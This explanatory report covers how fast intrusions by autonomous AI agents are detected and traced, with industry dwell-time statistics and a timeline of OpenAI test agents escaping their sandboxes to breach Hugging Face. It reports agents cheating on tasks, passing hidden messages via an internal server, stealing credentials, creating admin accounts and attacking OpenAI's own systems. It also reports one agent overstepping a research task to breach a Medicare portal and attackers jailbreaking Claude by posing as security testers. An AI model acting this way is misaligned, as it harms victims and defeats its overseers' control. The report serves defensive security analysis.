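# How quickly intrusions by autonomous AI agents can be detected and attributed

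## What an agent intrusion is and which intervals can be timed

An agent intrusion is unauthorized access to a computer system in which an AI agent chooses most of the steps, whether or not a person intended the access. An agent is an AI model connected to tools that chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions. Its operator is the person or organization that set it running and gave it its task. Detection means noticing the intrusion, and attribution means establishing which machine, operator and responsible party are behind it.

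The public record of such intrusions is short. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company, which develops the Claude models, detected in mid-September of that year. Anthropic believed it was the first documented cyberattack executed largely without human intervention at scale. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and further disclosures followed within weeks.

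### How an agent breaks in

A language model on its own only produces text. An engineer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that reads the model's output and carries out any tool calls, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a request to another computer. The program then feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next step without anyone having to type anything. In an alignment assessment of four break-ins by its models, Anthropic described runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each, in which reasoning and tool calls alternated with no human turn.

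To enter a system, an agent needs either a credential (a password, token or key that the system accepts as proof of identity) or a flaw that lets a request through without one. It can get in without advanced techniques. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins it covers to basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login.

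An intruder usually starts with a small foothold, such as one account or one server. The intruder then maps the surrounding network, collects more credentials and uses them to reach other machines, a stage that security staff call lateral movement. Finally, the intruder finds valuable data and copies it out. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people approved each move to the next stage, and the agent did most of the work within each stage. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, the agent worked for two to six hours and its human supervisor for five to twenty minutes. By comparison, intruders of all kinds stayed undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, according to the security firm Mandiant (2026).

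An agent intrusion can involve several organizations. The victim is the organization whose systems the agent enters without authorization. The source organization is the one whose systems or account the agent runs on, and the developer is the company that trained the model. An intermediary is a third party whose service or account the agent's traffic passes through. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, was the developer, operator and source organization when its agents entered Hugging Face. An intermediary is also a victim if the agent broke into its server to use it as a relay.

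### Three cases, and where intent matters

In some intrusions, a criminal or a state directs the agent. In the 2025 campaign, for example, a group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organizations and got into a handful. The group's members chose the targets and made the main decisions, which amounted to an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. They got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive testing.

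In other cases, a legitimate operator's agent oversteps its task. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned ordinary desk research on medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to another, Services Australia, according to the chronology in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

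An agent can also leave a test environment. Developers measure their models' hacking ability with exercises in which the agent must break into a mock target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the company had told its agents they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open, and the agents attacked three real organizations. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a similar exercise, though they had to exploit an unknown software flaw to get out. These cases are not always easy to distinguish from those of an overstepping agent, since the Medicare agent was also an internal model running without the safeguards of a public product.

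These differences matter little for detection. Victims detect intruders through telemetry, the records that systems keep of logins, commands, network connections and requests. A detection rule is a condition on telemetry that raises an alert when met, such as a login from a country where the company has no staff. A stolen password leaves the same login record whether a spy or a market researcher started the agent, and the victim has to shut the account either way. Intent has some influence, since a spy has reason to hide and a researcher has none, but victims can still miss an intruder that doesn't hide. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of its four incidents, yet the two victims it managed to reach in July had noticed nothing.

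Attribution depends much more on intent. A legitimate company keeps records that tie the agent to its own account, and it may come forward once it has read them. A criminal will not come forward, so investigators have to work from the traces left on the victim's systems. Intent also affects who is legally responsible. To convict someone of unauthorized access under Australia's Criminal Code, prosecutors must prove that a person intended it, and the law firm Sparke Helmore expects this to be difficult when a model acted on its own. In such a case, investigators could identify the machine, the company and the model within a day and still be unable to name an offender.

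### One timeline, seven points

An invented case helps define the terms. A market-research firm tells its agent to compile freight prices. On 2 March the agent finds a password in some published code and uses it to log in to a freight company's internal price database. It connects through a server that the research firm rents from a hosting company. On 4 March a detection rule at the freight company flags an unusually large read from the database. The analyst on duty mistakes the read for a backup and closes the alert. A week later a colleague compares the alert with the login records and sees that the employee whose password was used had been on leave. The freight company changes the password the next day and asks the hosting company who rents the server. Before the hosting company answers, the research firm reviews its agent's activity, finds the login on 18 March, and writes to the freight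 company on 21 March. On 30 March the freight company publishes an account that names the research firm.

| Point | What happens | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| A. First access | The agent first enters one of the victim's systems without authorization | 2 March |
| B. First alert | A detection rule or a person at the victim flags some trace of the activity | 4 March |
| C. Recognition as an intrusion | The victim concludes that an outsider got in | 11 March |
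| D. Containment | The agent loses its access | 12 March |
| E. Identification of the source organization | Someone, on any side, links the intrusion to the organization on whose systems or account the agent ran | 18 March |
| F. Notification of the victim | The source organization tells the victim | 21 March |
| G. Public attribution | A party with evidence publicly names who was behind the intrusion | 30 March |

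Every interval is a difference between two of these points.

| Interval | Difference | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Alert delay | B − A | 2 days |
| Recognition delay | C − B | 7 days |
| Dwell time | C − A | 9 days |
| Containment time | D − C | 1 day |
| Tracing time | E − C | 7 days |
| Notification time | F − E | 3 days |
| Publication delay | G − E | 12 days |

Dwell time is the established measure. Reed (2023), in an article for IBM, explains median dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present in the target's environment before detection. This definition doesn't specify who detects the attacker, which hardly matters when only the victim is looking. With agents, the source organization may be looking too, so dwell time has to be counted as ending only when the victim learns of the intrusion. Similarly, notification time starts when the source organization itself discovers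 its agent's role, which coincides with point E only if nobody else discovered it first. If the hosting company had given the freight company the research firm's name on 15 March, tracing time would have been four days, but notification time would still have started on 18 March.

The intervals overlap, so adding up the whole column would count many days twice. Dwell time already includes the alert delay and the recognition delay. Containment and tracing both start at recognition and run at the same time, often done by different people. Dwell time, tracing time and publication delay follow one another without overlapping, and in the invented case they add up to the 28 days from first access to public attribution. The freight company waited ten days between learning that it had an intruder and learning whose agent it was. Tracing took seven of those days, and the research firm had the answer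 for the other three before sending it.

The points can also occur in a different order. If nobody had reopened the closed alert, the freight company would have learned of the break-in from the letter of 21 March, after 19 days of dwell time. Notification time would still be three days, but tracing time would be minus three days, because the source organization was known before the victim had anything to trace. Real cases have followed this order. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July 2026 and notified the organizations on 27 July. A negative tracing time does not measure how well anyone can follow a trail from victim to source, and averaging it with positive values would make tracing look faster than it is. Cases in which the source noticed first should be counted separately.

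Containment can come before recognition. One of Anthropic's agents uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where it stayed available for about an hour until PyPI's security systems removed it. This prevented further downloads, but at least one company had already lost credentials through the package. That company was among the victims that didn't know about the intrusions until Anthropic's review.

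Dating these points also takes care. First access is nearly always reconstructed from old records, and its date moves back if investigators find an earlier login. A notification may be read long after it is sent. OpenAI sent its email about the Medicare portal at 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian eastern time, and Information Age reports that Services Australia's security team found it at 2.12 pm the next day. Notification time ends when the email is sent and dwell time ends when it is read, so the 35 and a half hours in between count only toward dwell time. It was still 9 September in San Francisco when the email was sent, so intervals measured in hours need all times converted to one time zone.

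### Who holds which records

The victim's telemetry covers activity on its own machines, such as who logged in, which commands ran, and which files and database rows left the network. It shows the effects of the agent's actions but very little about their origin. The operator's instructions, the model's reasoning and the account that paid for the computing have to be found elsewhere. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) drew on more than 17,000 recorded events, from which the company could recognize an autonomous agent framework but not the model driving it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that OpenAI had to identify the model. Telemetry also has gaps on the victim's own network. Espionage groups favor devices such as routers and remote-access gateways, which, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), typically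 lack the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers.

The source organization holds the transcript, if it kept one. The transcript records the task, the model's written reasoning, and every tool call and reply. A reader can see in it why the agent turned to a particular address, which the victim's telemetry can't show. But it covers the victim's side only through the replies the agent received, so it may not show whether the victim's systems raised an alert, or whether a server in a reply belonged to a hospital or to a mock company in an exercise. Someone also has to read the transcript to find the intrusion. In August 2026, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, in a batch of transcripts that its July search had missed. If the operator is a criminal, the criminal normally holds the transcript.

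A developer that sells access to its model over the internet receives the text that the agent sends to the model, generates the text that the model returns, and knows the customer's account. This let Anthropic see one campaign against about 30 organizations, while each target could have seen only the attack on itself. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. If the operator downloads a model and runs it on its own hardware, the developer has no records.

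Intermediaries hold the records that connect the two ends of an intrusion. The victim sees an address that belongs to a hosting company, and only that company can identify which customer was using it at that minute and where the customer connected from. The company usually won't know what the traffic was for. Occasionally an intermediary has much more evidence. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* recounts a case in which the owner of a hijacked server downloaded the attacker's working directory before cleaning up the machine. The attacker had installed the agents on the server itself, so analysts could recover the full session logs from the directory, including the attacker's prompts and the model's reasoning. Logs from an intermediary also helped Hugging Face. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's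 later timeline, which its investigators pieced together by matching their own platform logs with agent logs from an outside sandbox that the agent had taken over as a relay.

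## What industry dwell-time figures measure

The most widely cited dwell-time figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that companies hire to investigate break-ins. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers its investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities.

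Victims found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52 percent of cases. An outside party told them in 34 percent, and the attacker told them in the other 14 percent, generally to demand money. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives a median dwell time for 2025 of about nine days when the victim found the intrusion and 25 days when an outsider did. The 2024 medians were similar, at 10 and 26 days, and *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) also gives a median of 5 days for cases in which the attacker notified the victim. Help Net Security gives 11 days for outside notification in 2024, but that was the median for all cases.

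Both medians fell by a day, and victims caught a larger share of intrusions themselves, yet the overall median rose by three days. This is possible because a median depends only on the middle case. The total number of cases discovered within two weeks can fall while each group's median barely changes. Mandiant did see slightly fewer discoveries within a week and more between one week and six months.

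M-Trends also gives a much shorter interval, for hand-offs between criminal groups. Some groups specialize in gaining access and then pass it to a second group, which steals data or deploys ransomware. The median time from first access to hand-off was 22 seconds in 2025, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. Hand-offs occurred in only 9 percent of the investigations, according to Help Net Security. According to Mandiant researchers cited by Kovacs (2026) in SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026*, they can be this fast because the first group often delivers the second group's malware automatically instead of advertising the access on a forum. The second group does not always start work at once. In one case, its earliest hands-on activity came about 70 minutes after the first infection.

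### The series since 2011

Mandiant has published a median dwell time for more than a decade. The older values below come from RSA Conference's *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before* and Bisson (2018), and the later ones from Google Cloud (2022) and ITWeb's *Global median dwell time declines to just over two weeks* (2023).

| Cases investigated | Median dwell time | Source |
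|---|---|---|
| First report with the figure, 2011 | 416 days | RSA Conference |
| 2015 | 146 days | Kovacs |
| 2016 | 99 days | Bisson |
| 2017 | 101 days | Bisson |
| Period ending September 2020 | 24 days | Google Cloud |
| October 2020 to December 2021 | 21 days | Google Cloud |
| 2022 | 16 days | ITWeb |
| 2023 | 10 days | Kutscher |
| 2024 | 11 days | Kutscher |
| 2025 | 14 days | Mandiant |

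Mandiant (2025) described the rise in 2024 as the first since the series began, overlooking the small one in 2017.

Better detection surely explains some of the long decline in median dwell time. But between 2020 and 2024, while the median more than halved, the share of intrusions that victims detected themselves fell from 59 percent, according to CISO MAG's *Global Median Dwell Time Drops Below One Month* (2021), to 43 percent. Unless Mandiant changed how it sorts cases, something other than victims' own detection must have contributed. One possible cause is the growth of extortion, in which the attacker ends the dwell time by contacting the victim.

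### Other companies, other clocks

Several other companies publish times that often appear next to Mandiant's. Most of them measure something else.

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports a median of three days from the start of an attack to its detection. It covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, 84 percent of them from organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees. About two thirds of the cases involved customers whose systems Sophos already monitored around the clock. The median was two days for those customers and five days for organizations that called in Sophos' incident responders. The overall median therefore depends heavily on the mix of customers. A year earlier it had fallen from four days to two, and SecurityBrief UK attributed the drop to the inclusion of monitored customers in the data, which can lower the median even if no victim detects attacks faster.

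CrowdStrike (2026) publishes breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another machine. It averaged 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, 65 percent faster than the year before, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. Breakout time ends when the intruder moves, whether or not anyone has noticed, so it measures how long a defender has before the intrusion spreads.

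Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) also measures how quickly attackers act. The company's Unit 42 team found that the fastest quarter of intrusions went from first access to data theft in 1.2 hours, down from 4.8 hours the year before. The team handled more than 750 major incidents, all serious enough that the victim's own security staff asked for help.

Verizon's annual breach report covers more than 22,000 breaches, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). But the time figure that drew attention in 2026 was how long organizations took to fully patch known flaws, which rose from 32 days to 43. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* calls the 43-day figure a mean, while Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) calls it a median.

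IBM's figure is the longest. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports a mean of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, six days more than in IBM's 2025 analysis. This includes the time needed to contain the breach, which dwell time excludes. A few very long cases can also raise a mean sharply. If five intrusions last 2, 3, 5, 10 and 400 days, the median is 5 days and the mean is 84.

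| Source | Latest figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Median 14 days | First compromise | Discovery, including notice from outside | Targeted attacks it investigated |
| Sophos | Median 3 days | Start of the attack | Detection | Its customers, mostly smaller organizations |
| CrowdStrike | Average 29 minutes | First access | Move to another machine | Criminal intrusions it observed |
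| Palo Alto Networks | 1.2 hours, fastest quarter | First access | Data theft | Major incidents it was hired for |
| Verizon, in Center for Internet Security | 43 days | A known flaw needs repair | Complete patch | Organizations surveyed on patching |
| IBM, in ASIS International | Mean 247 days | Breach | Containment | Organizations that had a data breach |

The security firms' figures come from their own cases, which are not a random sample of intrusions. A company that catches an intruder within the hour and changes the password has little reason to hire Mandiant, so many of the quickest detections never enter the data. This omission makes the median dwell time too long, though others have the opposite effect.

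### Cases that attackers report themselves

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files, often after copying them, and demand payment. They can't collect unless the victim knows about the attack. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attacker gave notice 44 percent of the time, the victim discovered the intrusion 41 percent of the time, and outsiders reported the rest. Across all of Mandiant's investigations, the attacker gave notice in 14 of every 100. Ransomware made up 13 percent of investigations, so it accounts for about 6 of those 14. Most of the other eight probably involved extortion over stolen data alone. In September 2025, for example, a group claiming to belong to the Cl0p gang emailed customers of Oracle's business software to say that it had stolen their documents. Mandiant traced successful break-ins back to August.

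Cases in which the attacker gave notice pull the median down. With a median of 14 days, 50 of every 100 cases are discovered by day 14. Suppose those 50 include all 14 cases in which the attacker gave notice. Without them, 36 of the remaining 86 would be discovered by day 14, which is fewer than half, so the median would be longer. Sophos' incident-response cases from 2024 show the same effect. The median was 4 days for ransomware, 11.5 days for everything else, and 7 days overall (Sophos, 2025).

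A ransom note also tends to arrive after the harm is done. In Sophos' latest data, attackers typically copied data out about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before detection. If a gang takes three days to finish and then announces itself, the victim's dwell time is three days regardless of how good its monitoring is, and it would be shorter if the gang worked faster.

### Intrusions that nobody finds

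Dwell-time figures come from caseloads of discovered intrusions, so they leave out any that nobody has found. Suppose intruders get into 100 organizations and victims find 70 of the intrusions, half of them within 14 days. A report on those 70 would give a median dwell time of 14 days, even though victims found only 35 of the 100 intrusions in that time. The median for all 100 would be the number of days within which victims found 50 of them. If they had found fewer than 50, that median could not be calculated yet.

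Because of the same omission, the median can rise when detection improves. In 2017, the median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 106 days to 175. Stuart McKenzie, then a vice president at Mandiant, told reporters that investigators had uncovered more intrusions that had been active for several hundred days, as Bisson recounts. Finding them was good news, but it raised the median. The rise to 14 days in 2025 is similarly ambiguous. Mandiant attributes it largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers, but it can't tell from its own cases whether such intruders have become harder to find or victims have become better at finding them.

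Missing records also shorten the figure. Intrusions involving Brickstorm, a tool that gives spies lasting access to network devices, went undiscovered for 393 days on average, while organizations commonly delete logs after 90. Investigators may therefore be unable to tell when the intruder first got in. If they base that date on the oldest surviving record, the dwell time they report is a minimum. Sophos found that problems with log retention had doubled in a year, mainly because of firewalls that kept records for seven days by default, and in some cases for only 24 hours.

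Medical researchers face a related problem when a trial ends and some of the patients are still alive. Leaving those patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Survival analysis, the standard remedy, counts each of them as having lived *at least* as long as the trial followed them. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The same method can count an intrusion that the victim hasn't found after 90 days as having a dwell time of at least 90 days.

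Take the 100 intrusions again, and suppose that an observer knows when each one began. By day 14 victims have found 35, which leaves 65. Of these, 15 began only 14 days before the count closed, so nobody knows how long they would have stayed hidden. The observer can follow the other 50, and victims find 10 of them by day 60. The estimated probability that an intrusion stays hidden for 60 days is

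65/100 × 40/50 = 0.52.

Each fraction is the share of the intrusions still under observation that stayed hidden through that stretch. Victims later find 25 of the last 40, which brings the total to 70. The median for the intrusions they found is still 14 days, but the median for all 100, according to the survival estimate, is after day 60. This method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, assumes that the 15 recent intrusions were neither easier nor harder to find than the others.

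Security firms learn of an intrusion only once somebody has found it, so their caseloads alone can't provide data on undetected cases. Exercises in which an organization pays testers to break in and records the starting time can provide some. Agent intrusions can provide more, because the organization the agent came from may have a transcript that dates the first access exactly. The two victims that had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them in July 2026 could count as censored cases in a dwell-time calculation, with first-access dates from Anthropic's records.

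### Which way agents should move dwell time

No published dwell-time series separates intrusions by AI agents from other intrusions, and the 2025 figures mostly cover intrusions by people. Google Cloud wrote that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Sophos could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its caseload, a deepfake video. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that its data predate the latest frontier models.

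CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) comes closer. It covers July 2025 to June 2026 and for the first time counts automated attacks as well as those a person carries out at a keyboard. AI agents were triggering leads at 2.5 times the rate humans were. But a lead is only activity for CrowdStrike's threat hunters to examine. They receive more than 14 million leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. Some of the agents may well have been doing legitimate work for the customer. The ratio shows that agents generate a lot of activity, but it doesn't measure how many intrusions they carried out.

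Agents could plausibly shorten dwell time. An agent that tries hundreds of commands in an hour generates more telemetry in that hour than a careful person would. Sophos argues that the pressure to outrun defenders may make attackers noisier than they intend, and that unskilled attackers using AI will add to the noise. Extortion should also lower the figure, because the ransom note arrives sooner if an agent does three days of a gang's work in three hours.

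The same speed could also make dwell times longer. An agent can copy a database and leave before an analyst opens the first alert, and it then produces no further activity to notice. Whether this lengthens the reported dwell time depends on the definition. Reed's definition counts only the time an attacker is present, so a two-hour visit could never count for more than two hours. Google Cloud's 2022 definition runs from compromise to discovery, so the count would continue until someone read the old logs, if they still existed. The second definition is the useful one for agents. Extra telemetry doesn't guarantee early discovery. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), a summary of the same 750 incidents, notes that the evidence was often already in the logs, but scattered across systems that staff had to piece together during the attack.

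Dwell time also depends on the attacker's aim. A spy wants to stay hidden, and an agent makes a long wait easier because no person has to do the waiting. An agent that has overstepped a legitimate task isn't hiding, but it also sends no ransom note to alert the victim. It often has a valid password, and 82 percent of CrowdStrike's detections in 2025 already involved no malware. If nothing breaks, the victim may learn of the intrusion only when the source organization reads the agent's transcripts.

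An attacker's aim seems to affect dwell time more than speed does. Criminal breakouts became much faster in 2025, yet Mandiant's median dwell time rose, although the breakout figures come from another firm, which sees different cases. Sophos' data allow speed and dwell time to be compared within one caseload. The median time for attackers to go after Active Directory, the system that controls accounts on most Windows networks, was 3.4 hours, 70 percent faster than the year before. The time from that attempt to detection grew by 16 percent. Dwell time in Sophos' incident-response cases still fell from seven days to five, which the firm credits to both quicker attackers and quicker defenders. Differences in aim are associated with much larger gaps in dwell time, such as 122 days for espionage compared with 14 days for Mandiant's cases overall.

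Agents working for extortionists should therefore shorten dwell time, while agents that spy or overstep should lengthen it. A single median for all agent intrusions would then depend mostly on how many of each kind a security firm investigated. Even if detection improved so much that victims learned of every intrusion within a day, it might still come too late to prevent theft. The fastest quarter of attackers in Palo Alto Networks' figures reached the data in 72 minutes.

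## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, interval by interval

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented agent intrusion so far. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published detailed timelines, and outside researchers read the agents' transcripts. OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which consists of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet and searched Hugging Face for material about the test.

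Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 700 agents took part in the intrusion. About 95 percent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

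Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The first and last logged actions come from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Hatagale summarizes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*. A production worker is a server that processes the datasets people upload to Hugging Face.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
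| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet | OpenAI |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action in the logs that Hugging Face recovered | Hatagale |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face user credentials with the others | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production worker returns internal data to the agents | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a production worker | OpenAI |
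| 13 July, 14:14 | Last logged action | Hatagale |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, source unknown | Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | OpenAI |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring alert fires at OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation runs | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies link their cases | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | OpenAI |

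These times give the following intervals. OpenAI gives no hour for the link on 20 July, so the interval that ends there is a range.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First internet access to first data from Hugging Face | 3 days 4 hours 32 minutes |
| First data from Hugging Face to last logged action | 2 days 9 hours 36 minutes |
| Last logged action to OpenAI's alert | 5 days 21 hours 49 minutes |
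| Last logged action to identification of the source | 6.4 to 7.4 days |
| First internet access to OpenAI's alert | 11 days 11 hours 57 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert to the first stopped runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Identification of the source to public attribution | About 1 day |

Tracing the agents took longer than any other stage after the break-in. They were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and another week passed before anyone knew whose they were. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it found the connection.

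Hugging Face's containment cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but they kept running at OpenAI for six more days and attacked OpenAI's research systems during that time. Some accounts say the attack lasted four and a half days, which is the span of the logs recovered from the outside server that the agents used as a relay. The logs start two days before the agents got any data out of Hugging Face.

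### Hugging Face's first alert

Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's report gives the time of Hugging Face's first alert. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which taken literally means Monday 13 July at the earliest. The last logged action, at 14:14 that day, came after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, so staff must have acted by then. Dwell time, counted from 04:38 on Saturday, was therefore between about 43 and 58 hours. The lower limit is less certain than the upper one because it depends on a literal reading of "earlier this week".

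The first alert probably fired before anyone acted on it. Hatagale writes that Hugging Face's security software had combined the separate signals into a coherent picture of an attack, but failed to rate the alert as critical and page the on-call team. noze concludes from the same timeline that the signals were never combined while the attack was running. Hatagale's account fits better with Hugging Face's original disclosure, in which the company credits the correlation of signals with exposing the compromise. Hatagale and noze agree that the software did not raise the alert's severity as it should have.

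Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes, "any day of the week". That wording suggests that an alert went unanswered for part of the weekend. The delay could have been more than two days if the alert fired soon after the first data left on Saturday morning, or a few hours at most if it fired on Monday morning.

The weekend mattered because the agents did most of their work then. noze reports 7,677 logged actions on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday, so 91 percent of the three-day total came before Monday. The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from their first command on one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of servers, which they had by about five o'clock on Sunday morning. Someone paged on Saturday afternoon could have interrupted them, unlike someone who first saw the alert on Monday.

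Two days is short next to Mandiant's 14-day median, but Hugging Face's reaction speed isn't the only reason the intrusion was short. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. This contributed to a sharp drop in activity against Hugging Face a day before the last logged action. With larger budgets, the agents could have done much more before Monday.

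The intruder may also have left traces before the first successful access. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* describes many attempts that Hugging Face's defenses blocked over several days without anyone reacting. Hatagale mentions an earlier attempt that Hugging Face's software rejected, but gives no date. If a blocked attempt raised an alert before 04:38 on 11 July, the alert delay would be negative.

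### When the intrusion began

The dwell time is counted from 04:38 on 11 July, when the agents first obtained internal data from one of Hugging Face's own machines. Before that, they had been using other people's Hugging Face accounts. On the morning of 10 July, one agent found 14 user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the platform, and shared them. Using someone else's credential is already unauthorized access, and counting from 09:41 that day would add 19 hours to the dwell time.

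OpenAI's agents had also used Hugging Face accounts in May. OpenAI reports that on 13 May an agent in a training run used an exposed credential to search the site for a missing file. On 26 May, agents found six exposed credentials, created a repository with them and set up a small relay application on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July intrusion. CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, goes further than OpenAI's description, citing researchers who reviewed the activity and said the agents hijacked user accounts and probed the site itself for vulnerabilities as early as May.

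Counting from 13 May would raise the dwell time from about two days to 61. It makes more sense to count the May access separately, because those agents were working on different tasks and most of the July agents' route did not exist yet. But this choice also makes the July figure look better, because it leaves out most of the time between the first use of Hugging Face users' accounts in May and the company learning of the intruder in July.

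### Warnings at OpenAI before 8 July

OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity before it reached Hugging Face in July. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. All the signs involved Artifactory, JFrog's server for software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents in sandboxes could install software without direct internet access. From 12 May, agents left notes for one another in the server's files. From 26 May, they also used it to fetch things from the internet.

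An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the first data left Hugging Face's servers. This didn't stop anything because the information did not reach the right people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July incident were unaware of the message board and did not grasp what the agents' communication meant. Training continued in the same environment. On 11 June, OpenAI started training a new, "highly persistent" model with access to Artifactory, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

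The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which one machine checks many others to see which services they offer. Intruders often do this to map a network. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory only the evening before. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. One possible reason is that hacking is expected in a test of hacking ability, which makes it hard to tell when a run has gone wrong.

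The agents then overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an administrator account that the agents had created on 26 June, nearly nine days earlier. The outage, rather than a detection rule, led to the discovery. This time OpenAI acted fast. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after opening the incident. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

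The repair failed because it addressed only the flaw the agents had used. Agents still faced impossible tasks and could still reach a server with its own internet connection. At 12:56 on 6 July, the rebuilt server rejected three requests for outside addresses. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the server came back online, a request succeeded. The agents soon had a new message board as well, since the rebuild had deleted the old one only as a side effect.

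Most of these failures did not come from poor monitoring. Staff saw the message board in May and again on 27 June, yet the leaders who dealt with the compromise on 5 July did not know about the board. Better alerts would have helped only if someone who knew enough of the history had the authority to stop the evaluations. Monitoring did fall short after 8 July. OpenAI's table of key events lists no alert between then and 19 July, a period that includes the whole intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has since deployed monitoring of agents' reasoning that would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

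### The alert of 19 July

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, early on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the identities that Artifactory uses to access other internal services. By then, the agents had turned to OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI states that this activity was not part of the chain of events behind the Hugging Face compromise and that at first nothing pointed to a connection, but the alert finally led the company to the cause of the compromise.

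It was therefore partly luck that tracing took only a week. The investigation started because the agents attacked a second target, which OpenAI was monitoring. Neither the intrusion at Hugging Face nor the company's announcement on 16 July had led OpenAI to the agents. If they had stopped after Hugging Face, tracing would probably have taken longer, though nobody can say by how much.

OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool, took control of an underlying server and created a new administrator account. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 on 20 July, eight hours after the agents created it. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving this family of research models, but then found another copy still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

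### How the companies matched their cases

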